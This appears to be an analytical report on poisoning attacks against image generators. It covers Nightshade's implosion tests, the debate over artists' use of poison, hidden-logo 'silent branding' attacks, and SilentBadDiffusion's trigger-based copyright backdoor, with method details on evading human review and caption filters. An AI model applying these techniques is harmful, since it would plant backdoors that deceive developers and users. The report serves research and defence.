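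| Poisoned concepts | Poison's share of the data | AD, dirty-label | Utility, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Utility, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 0.884 | 0.441 | 0.884 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.446 | 0.663 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 0.416 | 0.453 | 0.552 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 0.356 | 0.465 | 0.473 |

With both kinds of poison, utility fell steadily as AD rose. The damage also extended to unpoisoned words. With 500 dirty-label concepts, 34% of the pictures for unpoisoned words matched their prompts, compared with 37% for poisoned words. The cross-attention maps mostly showed scattered noise instead of the outline of an object. When a prompt named two objects, such as a book under a clock, the maps for the two words looked much the same, as if the model could no longer distinguish the two objects. Poisoning 500 less common nouns instead harmed other words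 almost exactly as much.

AD is a weaker predictor of damage when the kind of poison or the model changes. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts did more damage than dirty-label poison in 100, despite a slightly lower AD (0.465 against 0.470). This is probably because AD relies on CLIP, while the perturbations target the generator's own image encoder, so CLIP captures only part of the change. The same dirty-label data also affected models very differently. With 500 concepts poisoned, utility fell to 0.384 in SDXL and to 0.116 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which often produced a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the encoders and decoders of these two models handle unusual features poorly.

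### Many concepts, or simply a lot of poison?

At 500 concepts, just 40 poisoned pairs per concept added up to 20,000 of the 50,000 pairs in this test, or 40%. A model might well deteriorate if that much of its new training data were wrong in any way. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024), however, found a benefit from limited corruption, which in one test meant swapping captions between random pairs.

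Ding and colleagues have some evidence that the variety of concepts matters as well as the amount of poison. They trained a model from scratch on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures in only ten classes, and added 3,000 mislabelled pairs for each class they poisoned. With eight classes poisoned, nearly a third of the data was mislabelled, but the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. They attribute this to ten words being simple to learn. The results aren't entirely consistent, since accuracy on untouched classes was only 62% when they poisoned just two.

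The test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is less informative than it first appears. The model imploded when more than 50 of the 100 classes in the update were poisoned, but every image-text pair in a poisoned class was mislabelled. More than half of the update was therefore false at that point, and all of it was false when all 100 classes were poisoned.

Overlapping bleed-through could explain much of the general failure. In the tests on SDXL, each poisoned concept had on average 18 neighbours, out of about 2,000 concepts, that failed roughly 70% of the time at 100 poisoned pairs. If attackers poison 500 of the 2,000 at random, a typical unpoisoned concept will have four or five poisoned ones that close to it, each pulling it towards a different concept. This rough calculation fits the idea that the model learns a meaningless average. It also suggests that poisoning more concepts does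 more damage mainly because it leaves more of the others close to a poisoned one.

A later study shows that a model can hold hundreds of false associations without imploding. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted 500 of them in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each tied to a rare trigger word. The model still drew ordinary prompts correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% before the attack. The attackers in this study could retrain the model directly, which someone who only posts pictures online cannot do, but the result supports the view that implosion comes from conflicting associations for the same words, since the triggers keep the false associations separate from the true ones.

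Wang and colleagues also ran a version of Nightshade for comparison, with eight attackers modifying the same model in turn. At 500 concepts, accuracy on ordinary prompts dropped to 56.7%, which broadly agrees with Shan and colleagues' results. But the FID rose only from 18.7 to 21.57, a much smaller loss of quality than the near-noise images Shan and colleagues reported for SDXL. The FID may be unreliable, because the table gives the same values for a different attack at both 150 and 500 concepts, which may be a copying error.

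Attackers would need a very large number of pictures to reach such shares of a real model's training data. Forty percent of a collection the size of MONET would be more than 41 million pictures, and even the 5% or so that damaged the Chicago group's smaller model would be about five million. With 100 poisoned concepts, or about 1% poison, that model's CLIP score fell only from 0.31 to 0.29, and 1% of MONET is still about a million pictures. A small update is a more plausible target, since a large group could supply 20,000 pictures. But those pictures would all have to enter the same batch of 50,000, making up 40% of it. They would also have to cover hundreds of different subjects, and people acting independently would probably concentrate on popular ones. The tests on Stable Diffusion and SDXL don't show what hundreds of poisoned concepts would do at a total share below 1%.

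### Going back to an earlier version

Further training on clean data only partly repairs an imploded model. Ding and colleagues tested this on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with 500 clean-label poisoned concepts, whose pictures matched their prompts 56.6% of the time. The match rate rose to 70.2% after training on 10,000 clean pairs and 73.3% after 30,000, well short of the 90% of an unpoisoned model. Most of the improvement came early, so closing the remaining gap this way could take a great deal of data.

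They recommend going back to the last version saved before the attack, and Shan and colleagues likewise see few alternatives. This is simple for a company that keeps copies of its models. A model that draws noise for "a person" is also unlikely to pass a casual check before release, so the company would lose only the computing time for one update and whatever the model had gained from the new data. Damage to a single concept may last longer, because a developer can release the model without noticing it. Going back also leaves the poisoned pictures in the company's collection, so the next update will fail too unless someone finds and removes them.

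## The case for poisoning as a protection for artists

In January 2024 the Chicago group released Nightshade as a free program for artists. The group argues that artists cannot stop companies from copying their pictures, so they should make the copies risky enough to train on that companies would rather pay for a licence. In a release statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), the group said it aimed to increase "the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to break models. Shan and colleagues have compared the program to hot sauce in a lunch that someone keeps stealing from the office fridge.

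### Why the group distrusts opt-outs

Artists who object to AI training can add their work to an opt-out list or use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to leave alone. Neither blocks a crawler that ignores it. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that large companies have promised to respect robots.txt, but see no incentive for smaller ones to do so. They add that nobody can reliably detect a violation. In their release statement, they call opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable".

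Opt-outs can have legal force in the EU, so calling them "unenforceable" is too strong there. EU copyright law lets companies mine online works for commercial purposes unless the owner has reserved the right, and ignoring a valid reservation can be an infringement. *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a study by the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), covers the mechanisms creators can use to opt out.

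But an artist still has to show that a company used the picture, and few companies publish a list like LAION's. A model's output may not help much either. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) describes an MIT study that compared generated images with counterfactual versions to see whether particular training pictures were responsible. The researchers concluded that nobody can draw a direct causal link from a diffusion model's output to one artwork. A court can order a company to disclose its data, but only after someone has paid for a lawsuit. The group's complaint about verification is therefore stronger than its complaint about enforcement.

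### Raising the price of scraping

The case for deterrence starts with the poison's potency, because developers will probably never collect most of the poisoned pictures. Artists therefore have to post them widely. If a hundred pictures can spoil a model's output for a word and a crawler collects one in fifty, artists need to post 5,000, which is a lot for one person but feasible for a group.

The damage also has to be hard to undo. Machine unlearning tries to make a finished model forget particular training examples, but Shan and colleagues consider it impractical for large generators. In his doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), Shan also reports a test of whether ordinary updates remove the poison. The group poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained the model on an additional 200,000 clean image-text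 pairs. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. However, the clean pairs were a random sample, and at the usual frequencies only a few hundred of them would have concerned the poisoned concept. A developer who knew which concept was poisoned could collect many more clean pairs for it.

Developers could instead catch the poison before training, but they would have to check millions or billions of pictures. Curators already run several automatic detectors over collections of that size, so the number of pictures is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. False alarms may be a bigger burden than the checking itself, and so may the work of updating a detector whenever the poison changes. In *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (Axios, 2023), Ben Zhao, the professor who leads the Chicago project, said he expected a "cat and mouse" game.

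Shan and colleagues argue that artists benefit even if developers can detect the poison. A developer who recognises a poisoned picture will presumably discard it, which is what the artist wanted. The poison then acts as a "do-not-train" mark that the developer obeys out of self-interest. The argument fails if the developer can clean the picture and train on it anyway, which a tool called LightShed is meant to demonstrate.

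In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the group describes the added cost of scraping as "a small incremental price on each piece of data". By a rough calculation, that price could be very small. If poison had ruined the first Stable Diffusion's entire $600,000 training run, the loss would have been a tenth of a cent for each of its 600 million pictures. Few artists would sell a licence for that, and a company that goes back to an earlier version after one bad update loses much less. Computing costs alone are therefore unlikely to make licensing the cheaper choice. To deter scraping, poison would have to cause failures that recur with every update, or faults that reach paying customers before the company notices them.

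Poison may not be the only pressure on companies to license images, though. According to the same article, Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images promise to cover customers' legal costs only for generators trained on pictures the companies have the right to use. Licensed data therefore already has commercial value, and the fear of poison could add to it.

Even then, the money might not reach the people who made the pictures. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) describes this problem in music, where Google reportedly paid one label more than $400 million, and where labels and publishers often fail to share such payments with artists. An illustrator whose employer owns the drawings could be in the same position. Independent artists who keep their rights have a better chance of being paid, but a company that needs millions of pictures will find it easier to sign one contract with a stock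 library than thousands with individuals.

### Glaze helps its user, Nightshade helps a group

The same laboratory had already released Glaze, which deals with a narrower problem. Someone who wants to imitate a living artist can download an open image generator and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, on that artist's work. Shan told IT Brew, for *Glaze aims to protect artists from AI* (2023), that a model can learn a style from five to ten images. IT Brew also quotes Kelly McKernan, an artist in Tennessee, who said of the results, "I can see my hand in this stuff".

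Glaze first makes a copy of the artist's picture in a different style, such as a realistic portrait redone in the manner of Van Gogh. It then searches for a perturbation that moves the original's features towards those of the copy, within a limit on visible change. An imitator who fine-tunes a model on Glazed portraits should get the wrong style. In a lecture covered by the University of Chicago Magazine, Zhao showed an imitation based on Glazed work by the painter Karla Ortiz. Her originals have realistic figures and high contrast, but the imitation was an abstract swirl vaguely like a Van Gogh. Nightshade uses a similar search, but aims at a different subject instead of a different style.

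*Glaze* (2023) reports that the tool of the same name disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time at a low level of perturbation, and more than 85% of the time against imitators who took countermeasures. An artist can get this benefit alone because their own pictures make up most of the imitator's training data. Those pictures are a negligible share of a large general model's training set. When Shan and colleagues tried Glaze and a similar tool, Mist, against such models, the tools did little better than plainly mislabelled pictures.

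Nightshade targets large shared models and does not protect its users from imitation. On the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page, the developers advise artists whose styles are at risk to apply Nightshade and then Glaze before posting, rather than Nightshade alone, although the combination may leave more visible marks. An artist posting on DeviantArt as sirielle quotes the developers' description of Glaze as a defensive tool for individuals and Nightshade as an offensive one that artists use "as a group".

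This creates a collective-action problem. The artist who poisons a picture bears the whole burden. Making one poisoned image takes 94 seconds on a high-end graphics card, according to Plagiarism Today's *Poisoning the AI Well*. On a computer short of memory, a 20-minute job can take five hours, the developers warn in the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*. But if companies start to pay for licences, every artist benefits, including those who never installed the program. Each artist does best by leaving the work to others, and if most reason that way, too few will poison their pictures. Plagiarism Today points out that earlier watermarking schemes also struggled because most photographers and artists take no steps to protect their pictures before posting them.

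Artists also need to poison the same concept in the same way. If one shifts pictures of cars towards cows and another shifts them towards toasters, their efforts partly cancel out. The developers therefore ask each user to confirm a single word for the main subject and to put that word near the picture, as alt text or a caption. All pictures of cars should then shift towards the same concept, such as a cow.

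Owners of many pictures can overcome the problem more easily. Shan and colleagues imagine Disney applying Nightshade to its pictures of Cinderella and agreeing with other owners on how to poison "mermaid". A studio that owns most of the pictures of a character can supply enough poison by itself and would receive much of the licence money. Nightshade may therefore suit a film studio best, even though its makers justify it by the weakness of individual artists.

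The "do-not-train" effect could give individual artists their own reason to take part, because an artist benefits directly when a model developer discards the picture. Labelling the picture as poisoned would be the surest way to get it discarded. Yet the tool's developers advise against labels in the user guide, because a labelled picture "will be easily identified and filtered out by model trainers". They treat filtering as a failure there, although it is a success by the paper's account. Both can be right, since filtering protects the artist who posted the picture but leaves the model unharmed and so does nothing for artists as a group. An artist who wants only to keep one picture out of training is better served by the label, while the wider threat depends on other artists leaving it off.

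### What artists and the group have made of it since

Artists took up Nightshade quickly, with 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Chicago Magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* reports that Zhao received the Concept Art Association's Community Impact Award for Nightshade and Glaze. According to Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison*, McKernan and the artist Autumn Beverly both gave the tools as a reason for putting their work back online after finding that AI companies had scraped it. The article also says the tools have symbolic value in uniting artists, which lasts even when the tools fail technically. An artist called Zakuga told Scientific American that the tools bring peace of mind, though the magazine also quotes experts who warn against relying on them for long.

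The idea has since spread beyond pictures. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface whose designers want to pollute unauthorised training in a similar way. In October 2026, the Substack user SugarRhi~ was still recommending Nightshade to photographers and visual artists in *AI Needs Our Data to Survive*.

The group has become more modest about its tools. The *Nightshade* paper called such techniques a "powerful disincentive", but in his 2025 dissertation Shan wrote that the tools "are not foolproof" and that skilled opponents can get around them. He now places more weight on their indirect influence. Borrowing an idea from the internet researcher David Clark, he describes AI as a "tussle" between parties with conflicting interests, in which researchers should give the weaker side a way to push back. He says the tools have come up in policy discussions and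 active court cases, and that several companies in creative industries want to use Nightshade on their own material.

Zhao spoke about the lessons of both projects in Chicago on 30 September 2026. In the abstract for *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, published by the IEEE, he argued that computer scientists must take responsibility for both the results of their research and how people use it. Critics of Nightshade could hold his group to the same standard.

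### Harm to developers who respect artists

A poisoned picture affects anyone who trains on it, whatever their conduct. Developers who use only licensed collections face little risk. *Artists turn AI against itself with tools designed to protect their work*, in Tom's Guide, names Adobe's Firefly as a model trained this way. University groups and volunteers who build open models from web data are more exposed because they have less money for filtering and retraining.

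Artists may object to open models too, because imitators use them to copy styles. Shan told Keegan that some collateral damage is worth accepting when artists have so little power. A related worry is that people will use poisoning to make models produce offensive pictures. Zhao answered in the Axios interview that developers "are responsible for what their models produce". His answer is reasonable for companies that collect data carelessly, but it does not excuse whoever plants the poison.

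The defence of poisoning as a deterrent is least convincing when a developer honours every opt-out it can find. If an illustrator blocks crawlers on a personal website and poisons the pictures there, a fan may still repost one on a site that allows crawling. The developer then collects a poisoned picture despite obeying both sites' instructions, and it has no warning because the illustrator followed the advice not to label the poison. Poisoning therefore punishes a developer for conduct that deterrence is supposed to reward.

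TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes activists who promote poisoning to make AI systems less useful in general, rather than to get companies to license artists' work. They would poison a company's data whether or not it bought licences, so they give it no reason to buy them.

### Is poisoning lawful?

Breen, a writer at *Entrepreneur*, mentions a critic who called Nightshade "illegal" hacking. In the United States, such a charge would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids knowingly causing the transmission of information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program, which could plausibly cover making a model draw cats when asked for dogs.

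Artists have a good answer, because they post pictures on their own pages and the developer's crawler fetches them. They neither break into a system nor send anything to the company. Their intent is harder to defend. The group says it wants to raise costs, not break models, but the program raises costs by damaging models, and the user guide calls Nightshade "a poison attack". A clear warning beside the picture would help an artist's defence, since the developer would then have chosen to take the risk. As with the ethical objection, the advice against labels weakens the artist's defence, though it makes the poison more effective.

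Artists who post on someone else's platform are bound by its terms. Shan notes in his dissertation that platforms have rewritten their terms to claim the right to train on what users upload. An artist who accepts such terms has arguably licensed the training, which removes the justification for poisoning. Platforms also commonly forbid harmful uploads. Artists who post on their own websites usually have no such agreement.

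The law might also restrict developers. Plagiarism Today suggests that removing Nightshade's changes could violate the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects "copyright management information". But the Act uses that term for details such as a work's title, its author's name and its terms of use, and Nightshade's changes convey none of these. The Act's separate ban on breaking digital locks also fits poorly, because anyone can open and copy a Nightshaded picture. A written notice of the artist's terms would be much more likely to qualify for protection.

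### Visible marks and a false sense of safety

Artists also object to how the tools alter their pictures. In the surveys for Glaze, they became less willing to post their work as the changes grew more visible. Even so, over 90% of artists were willing to use Glaze after seeing its results, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*. Nightshade's users can also choose a lower intensity, which leaves fainter marks but weakens the poison. This brings back the collective-action problem, because each artist gains by choosing the faintest setting and relying on others to use stronger poison.

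In *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI From Copying Artwork*, Honig, Rando and Carlini found that Glaze 2.0 altered pictures more noticeably than an earlier version but protected them no better against an imitator who first cleaned the images. The University of Chicago group replied that version 2.1 is stronger and that the effect of such cleaning varies considerably between artists and styles.

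A more serious charge is that the tools mislead the artists they are supposed to help. Brown Political Review warns of a "false sense of security" that could lead them to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The researchers behind LightShed likewise argue, in a University of Cambridge announcement, that artists urgently need stronger defences. The Chicago group does disclose limitations. On the University of Chicago's page about Glaze, it describes known attacks, and in the Nightshade guide it asks artists to read about the risks before they start.

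The harm a weak tool does depends on what the artist would have done without it. The *Glaze* (2023) paper describes the alternatives as doing nothing or no longer sharing work online, and the second would take away artists' main way of finding customers. An illustrator who has to post a portfolio anyway loses little if the protection fails, apart from processing time and some visible marks. Someone who had taken everything down and returned only because of the tools, as Beverly and McKernan partly did, has more to lose. Companies may already have copied the pictures by the time someone finds a weakness, and a later version of the program cannot protect those copies.

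## The threat of hidden advertising: logos that appear without a trigger

Artists poison pictures to make scraping expensive, but a company could use poison to advertise. For example, a backpack maker could publish a few thousand attractive pictures for other people to train on, with its logo in every one, perhaps on a mug or a shop window. If a designer uses the set to improve an image generator, some of the generator's pictures will include the logo even though no prompt mentions it, and the model's users will see the advertisement.

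*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this scheme and found that it works. The scheme relies on fine-tuning and on people sharing image sets and models on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset chooses every picture in it, so the poison can make up 100% of what the victim trains on. Poisoned pictures posted on the open web only work if a crawler collects them and clean pictures don't outweigh them.

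### How a logo becomes a habit

During training, a caption about a red bicycle helps the network recover the bicycle from the noisy image. A logo that appears in pictures of bicycles, kitchens and castles has no link to any of those words, and no caption mentions it. But it appears so often that the network can reduce its error by predicting it for any caption. The network therefore learns the logo as a general feature of pictures, just as a model trained on sharp photographs produces sharp pictures without being asked.

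The pictures have to vary for this to work. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English High Court judgment about watermarks in generated pictures, records that the technical experts for both sides agreed that a model trained on many copies of one watermarked picture will memorise the whole picture. To learn the watermark by itself, they said, the model probably has to see it on many different pictures with different captions.

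Jang and colleagues automated the editing with a program that first fine-tunes a copy of SDXL to draw the logo. To find a natural place for the logo, the program repeatedly adds a little noise to an original picture and has the model redraw it with a prompt for a pasted logo. The noise is too weak to change the layout, but the logo gradually emerges where it fits best, such as on a round plate or the front of a T-shirt. After a detector locates the logo, the program returns to the original picture and redraws only that area in the picture's own style, so that a yellow logo doesn't stand out in a black-and-white drawing. The method works poorly on plain surfaces such as snowfields, where any logo is conspicuous.

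A silently branded picture contains a logo that is visible to people and to every image encoder, whereas people can't see the catlike features in a Nightshade picture. Its caption also stays true, since adding a logo to a mug in a kitchen doesn't make "kitchen" a wrong description. A model trained on such pictures draws kitchens as well as it did before, but sometimes adds the branded mug. Users may not notice that anything is wrong, because a small emblem on a dog's collar is less obvious than a cat drawn in place of the dog.

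### How often the logo appeared

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on two sets of pictures. The first was a sample of 3,000 from a public collection made with Midjourney, representing the large, high-quality sets that people use to make a model follow prompts better. The second was a 78-card tarot deck, for people who want to copy its style. The main tests used eight invented logos, which SDXL could not have already learned. After training, they generated 100 pictures from varied new prompts and counted those in which a detector found the logo.

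| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set: generated pictures with the logo | Passes over the data before the first logo | Tarot set: generated pictures with the logo | Passes over the data before the first logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 28.0 | 14.3% | 82.3 |
| 50% | 25.6% | 19.5 | 21.3% | 42.5 |
| 100% | 45.0% | 10.4 | 39.7% | 28.0 |

In all six cases, the logo appeared less often in generated pictures than in the training data, at 40% to 57% of its share there. Still, 78 altered tarot cards were enough to put a logo in two of every five generated pictures, though a user who stopped training after ten passes over the cards would probably have seen no logo.

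The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the logo appeared in 28% of pictures after training on the Midjourney set and 45% after training on the tarot set. With FLUX, the figures were 24% and 34%. People and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, confirmed the logo in pictures that the detector had flagged. This checked for false alarms but not for misses. The detector can overlook highly stylised logos, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

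The group did not try the trigger-free attack with less than 25% poison. At lower percentages, the group tied the logo to words people often type. In one version, the poisoned pictures' captions included the phrase "4K, high quality", which many users add to prompts hoping for a better picture. In the other, the logo appeared only on backpacks.

| Poison's share of the data | Pictures with the logo, prompts with "4K, high quality" | Pictures with the logo, prompts with "backpack" |
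|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

Technically these words are triggers, but a user who types "backpack" doesn't know that. An advertiser might even prefer this version. A backpack maker gains more from having its logo on half of all backpacks than from having it on mugs and shields, and it needs to poison about a twentieth of the data instead of all of it.

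### Whether anyone would notice

People who reviewed the pictures one at a time did not detect the poisoned ones. Jang and colleagues gave participants 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals, and asked which were suitable for training and which looked manipulated. In the two sets, participants rejected 0.52% and 1.50% of the poisoned pictures, against 0.74% and 0.97% of the originals. GPT-4o rejected only 6.2% of the poisoned pictures, close to its false-alarm rate. The participants and GPT-4o both easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted on at random.

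The poisoned pictures averaged about 0.10 on LPIPS, the measure that Nightshade uses to limit visible change, which is above Nightshade's limit of 0.07. They pass inspection because the change looks like part of the scene. A filter that compares pictures with captions would also be unlikely to catch them, because the edits changed the match score by an average of only 0.008. With a change of that size, a picture that scored 0.31 before would still clear LAION's minimum of 0.28.

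Ordinary quality checks on the finished model would not raise suspicion either. After training on the Midjourney set, the model's CLIP score was 0.313 with the poison and 0.314 without it. On the tarot set, similarity to the deck's style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

An unnoticed logo can also spread to other models when users post generated pictures and other people train on them. When the group fine-tuned new models on pictures from poisoned ones, the new models also drew the logo, but less often, and the drop was larger where the logo was rarer to begin with. A first model that drew the logo 51% of the time led to a second that drew it 43% of the time, while a first model that drew it 18% of the time led to a second that drew it 7% of the time.

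### From a shared dataset to the whole web

These experiments fine-tuned already trained models on a few thousand pictures at most, so they don't show that an advertiser could plant a logo in a new model trained on billions of pictures. But stock-photo agencies have unintentionally come close to testing this by stamping watermarks on the preview pictures that scrapers collect.

A large dataset doesn't protect against unwanted logos if nearly everything in it has the same mark. WebVid-10M contains roughly ten million captioned video clips with watermarks, and according to *I2V-Adapter* (2023), these "inevitably appear" in the output of models trained on it. *VideoBooth* (2023) had the same problem and removed the watermark by training additional layers on clean videos.

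In the Getty case, the mark appeared on a smaller part of a much larger collection. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew watermarks from Getty Images or its subsidiary iStock on pictures for innocent prompts, including "photo of two girls hugging". Before the first release, an employee of Stability AI, the company behind the model, reported a watermark in perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. Pre-training on web data can therefore teach a model to draw a mark that nobody requested.

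But the watermarks appeared inconsistently. According to one complaint to the company, prompts with the words "vector art" very often produced an iStock watermark, but Stability's test of 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts on each of four versions produced none. Both experts thought this test probably underestimated the problem, partly because its prompts leaned towards artistic pictures. The watermarks were probably inconsistent because the model associated them with the kinds of picture that stock agencies sell.

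During later development, a Stability employee wrote that watermarks were in about half of the training data, and another wrote that an early version of SDXL was drawing one "every other generation". The two messages may concern different versions of the model, but they suggest the same rough proportionality as the experiments on fine-tuning. If the share of generated pictures with a logo is about half the share of training pictures with it, an advertiser who wants the logo in one of every hundred generated pictures has to supply 2% of the collection, or about two million pictures for a collection the size of MONET. Concept sparsity doesn't reduce this number, because a logo meant to appear for every prompt competes with the entire collection.

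Tying the logo to one product restores that advantage. Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *What's Pulling the Strings?* without editing any pictures. They downloaded 125 pictures of Pepsi, used a captioner to describe them, and shortened "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They duplicated these pairs to make 500 and mixed them with 100,000 ordinary ones, so the poison made up about 0.5% of the data. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew no clear logo in 160 pictures of a girl with a can of cola. After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, a recognisable Pepsi logo appeared in 3.4% of the pictures after four passes over the data and in 54.8% after ten.

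This attack was still tested by fine-tuning a model, which saw each Pepsi picture about 40 times. But it needed a far smaller share of poison than the trigger-free attack, and its pictures and shortened captions might appear on an ordinary product page.

Released models already add famous brands' logos unprompted, with no sign that anyone planted them. Chang and colleagues prompted nine models for 30 everyday objects and checked the results by eye. For the cola prompt, clear logos appeared in 9% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 41% from SDXL and 74% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Midjourney put a logo on 17 of 20 laptops. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) also found that newer models draw brands more faithfully. Average scores rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.75 for version 3.5, although some of the prompts named the brand.

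These results make the threat to pre-training plausible for an object that one brand can dominate, but they suggest that a new brand would find it harder. None of the five open models drew a clear logo on wallets, fries or energy drinks, although the web has many branded pictures of all three. An unknown backpack maker would need its pictures to outnumber both those of plain backpacks and those of every established competitor's backpacks.

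### Looking for a logo nobody knows

Since each poisoned picture looks innocent, Jang and colleagues suggest examining many together. They gave GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the whole set. It detected the repeated pattern and, once it had found the logo in one picture, consistently found it in later ones. The researchers did not report a detection rate or a false positive rate. They considered the method too expensive for large datasets, though the cost would hardly matter for a set of 78 tarot cards. Cheaper ways of screening whole collections exist, but a curator can only use them on data that is still stored in one place.

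Chang and colleagues built a detector for several kinds of poisoned data but concluded that it could not filter out the Pepsi pictures before training. The detector finds mismatches between a picture and its text, and a picture of a Pepsi can matches the word "cola".

Developers can also look for logos in the output. *CIDER* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) runs each generated picture through a logo detector and a check for brand-like styles. If either finds something, a vision-language model rewrites the prompt to steer the generator towards a different design. The paper's brand neutrality score runs from 0% to 100% and is higher when brands are fewer and less prominent. Four leading generators scored 30% to 32% on ordinary prompts and 44% to 52% with rewriting, so a good deal of branding remained.

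Simply asking for no logo raised those scores only to between 34% and 39%. In tests by Chang and colleagues, adding "without brand" to the prompt sometimes backfired. It raised the share of FLUX's laptops with a clear logo from 24% to 59%, perhaps because the word "brand" is associated with pictures that show one.

A detector trained on existing logos is a poor defence against a newly launched brand, as Chang and colleagues point out. Knowing which mark to look for helped Stability, which removed watermarked pictures from SDXL's training data before release. Getty's side then made 2,600 attempts to generate a watermark with SDXL and another late version, 1.6, without success, though separate tests produced one from SDXL and three from version 1.6. Someone who fine-tunes on a stranger's dataset does not know which logo to look for.

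That person can still run one simple check by generating a hundred pictures from unrelated prompts and looking for anything that keeps appearing. At the lowest rate in the trigger-free tests, about ten of the pictures would contain the logo. The check would miss a logo that appears only on backpacks unless some prompts mentioned backpacks.

Developers also have a legal reason to look for hidden logos. The High Court found that Stability AI had infringed trade marks because certain versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced Getty's watermarks. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) calls the infringement limited and historic. In a statement on the ruling, Getty Images (2025) stressed that the court held the model's provider responsible, not its users. On that reading, a company could be liable for a logo that someone else hid in its training data. An advertiser that planted its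 own logo would have little reason to sue and a weak case if it did, but an attacker could use the same method to plant the trade mark of a company that would sue.

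## The threat of manufactured copyright infringement

Someone who owns the copyright in a picture could poison a model's training data so that the model reproduces the picture, then sue the company that trained the model. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this a copyright infringement attack and describes a way to carry it out, SilentBadDiffusion.

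Developers commonly guard against infringement by removing copyrighted works from their training data, for instance when an artist opts out. The group, at the National University of Singapore, wanted to test this safeguard. SilentBadDiffusion gets around it by making a model reproduce a picture that the training data never contained as a whole.

### A picture in pieces

Suppose a painter owns a seaside scene with a crooked red lighthouse, a green rowing boat, a cat in a raincoat, a whale-shaped cloud and a string of paper lanterns. A vision-language model lists these five elements and describes each in a short phrase. Other programs find each element and cut it out along its outline.

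A language model then writes a caption of about 20 words that includes one of the phrases, such as "A crooked red lighthouse rises from the sand dunes at noon while two tired camels rest in its long shadow." An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, paints the dunes and camels around the painter's lighthouse. The software repeats this many times for every element, using a new scene each time. If a result looks too much like the original painting, the software makes another. Each picture takes about four seconds to make, and its caption describes it accurately.

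During training, the words "crooked red lighthouse" keep appearing with the same lighthouse, so the model learns to draw that one. The painter then enters a prompt that names all five elements, beginning "an image with a crooked red lighthouse, a green rowing boat". The model draws each element as it learned it, and the result can closely resemble the original painting.

That prompt is a trigger, although it reads like an ordinary description. The logo attack by Jang and colleagues needs no trigger, but in this attack the model behaves normally until someone lists the elements in a prompt. Hardly anyone except the painter would write such a prompt, so the painter may be the only person who ever sees the copy.

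Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy expired domains listed in a public dataset, but they acknowledge that changing the captions would be harder. The painter would probably have to publish new pages with suitable alt text and wait for a crawler to collect them.

### How often the picture came back

The group checked outputs for copying with Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), a network built for that purpose. Its score is a cosine similarity, like the CLIP score, but it compares two pictures. The group counted any score above 0.5 as infringement. The infringement rate is the share of 100 pictures generated from the trigger prompt that score above 0.5.

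In the main tests, the group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two situations. In one, a developer specialises the model on 842 captioned pictures of Pokémon, and the attacker's target is another Pokémon picture. In the other, a developer improves the model on 3,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetics, and the target is a picture made with Midjourney. The group attacked 20 targets in each situation and divided each target into about five elements.

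| Poison's share of the data | Pokémon: infringement rate | Passes before the first copy | Midjourney: infringement rate | Passes before the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 61 | 17.1% | 50 |
| 10% | 32.9% | 51 | 47.6% | 36 |
| 15% | 37.3% | 45 | 55.2% | 32 |

Training used 16 pictures per step, so at a 10% poisoning rate the first copy appeared after roughly 3,000 steps on the Pokémon set and 7,400 on the larger one.

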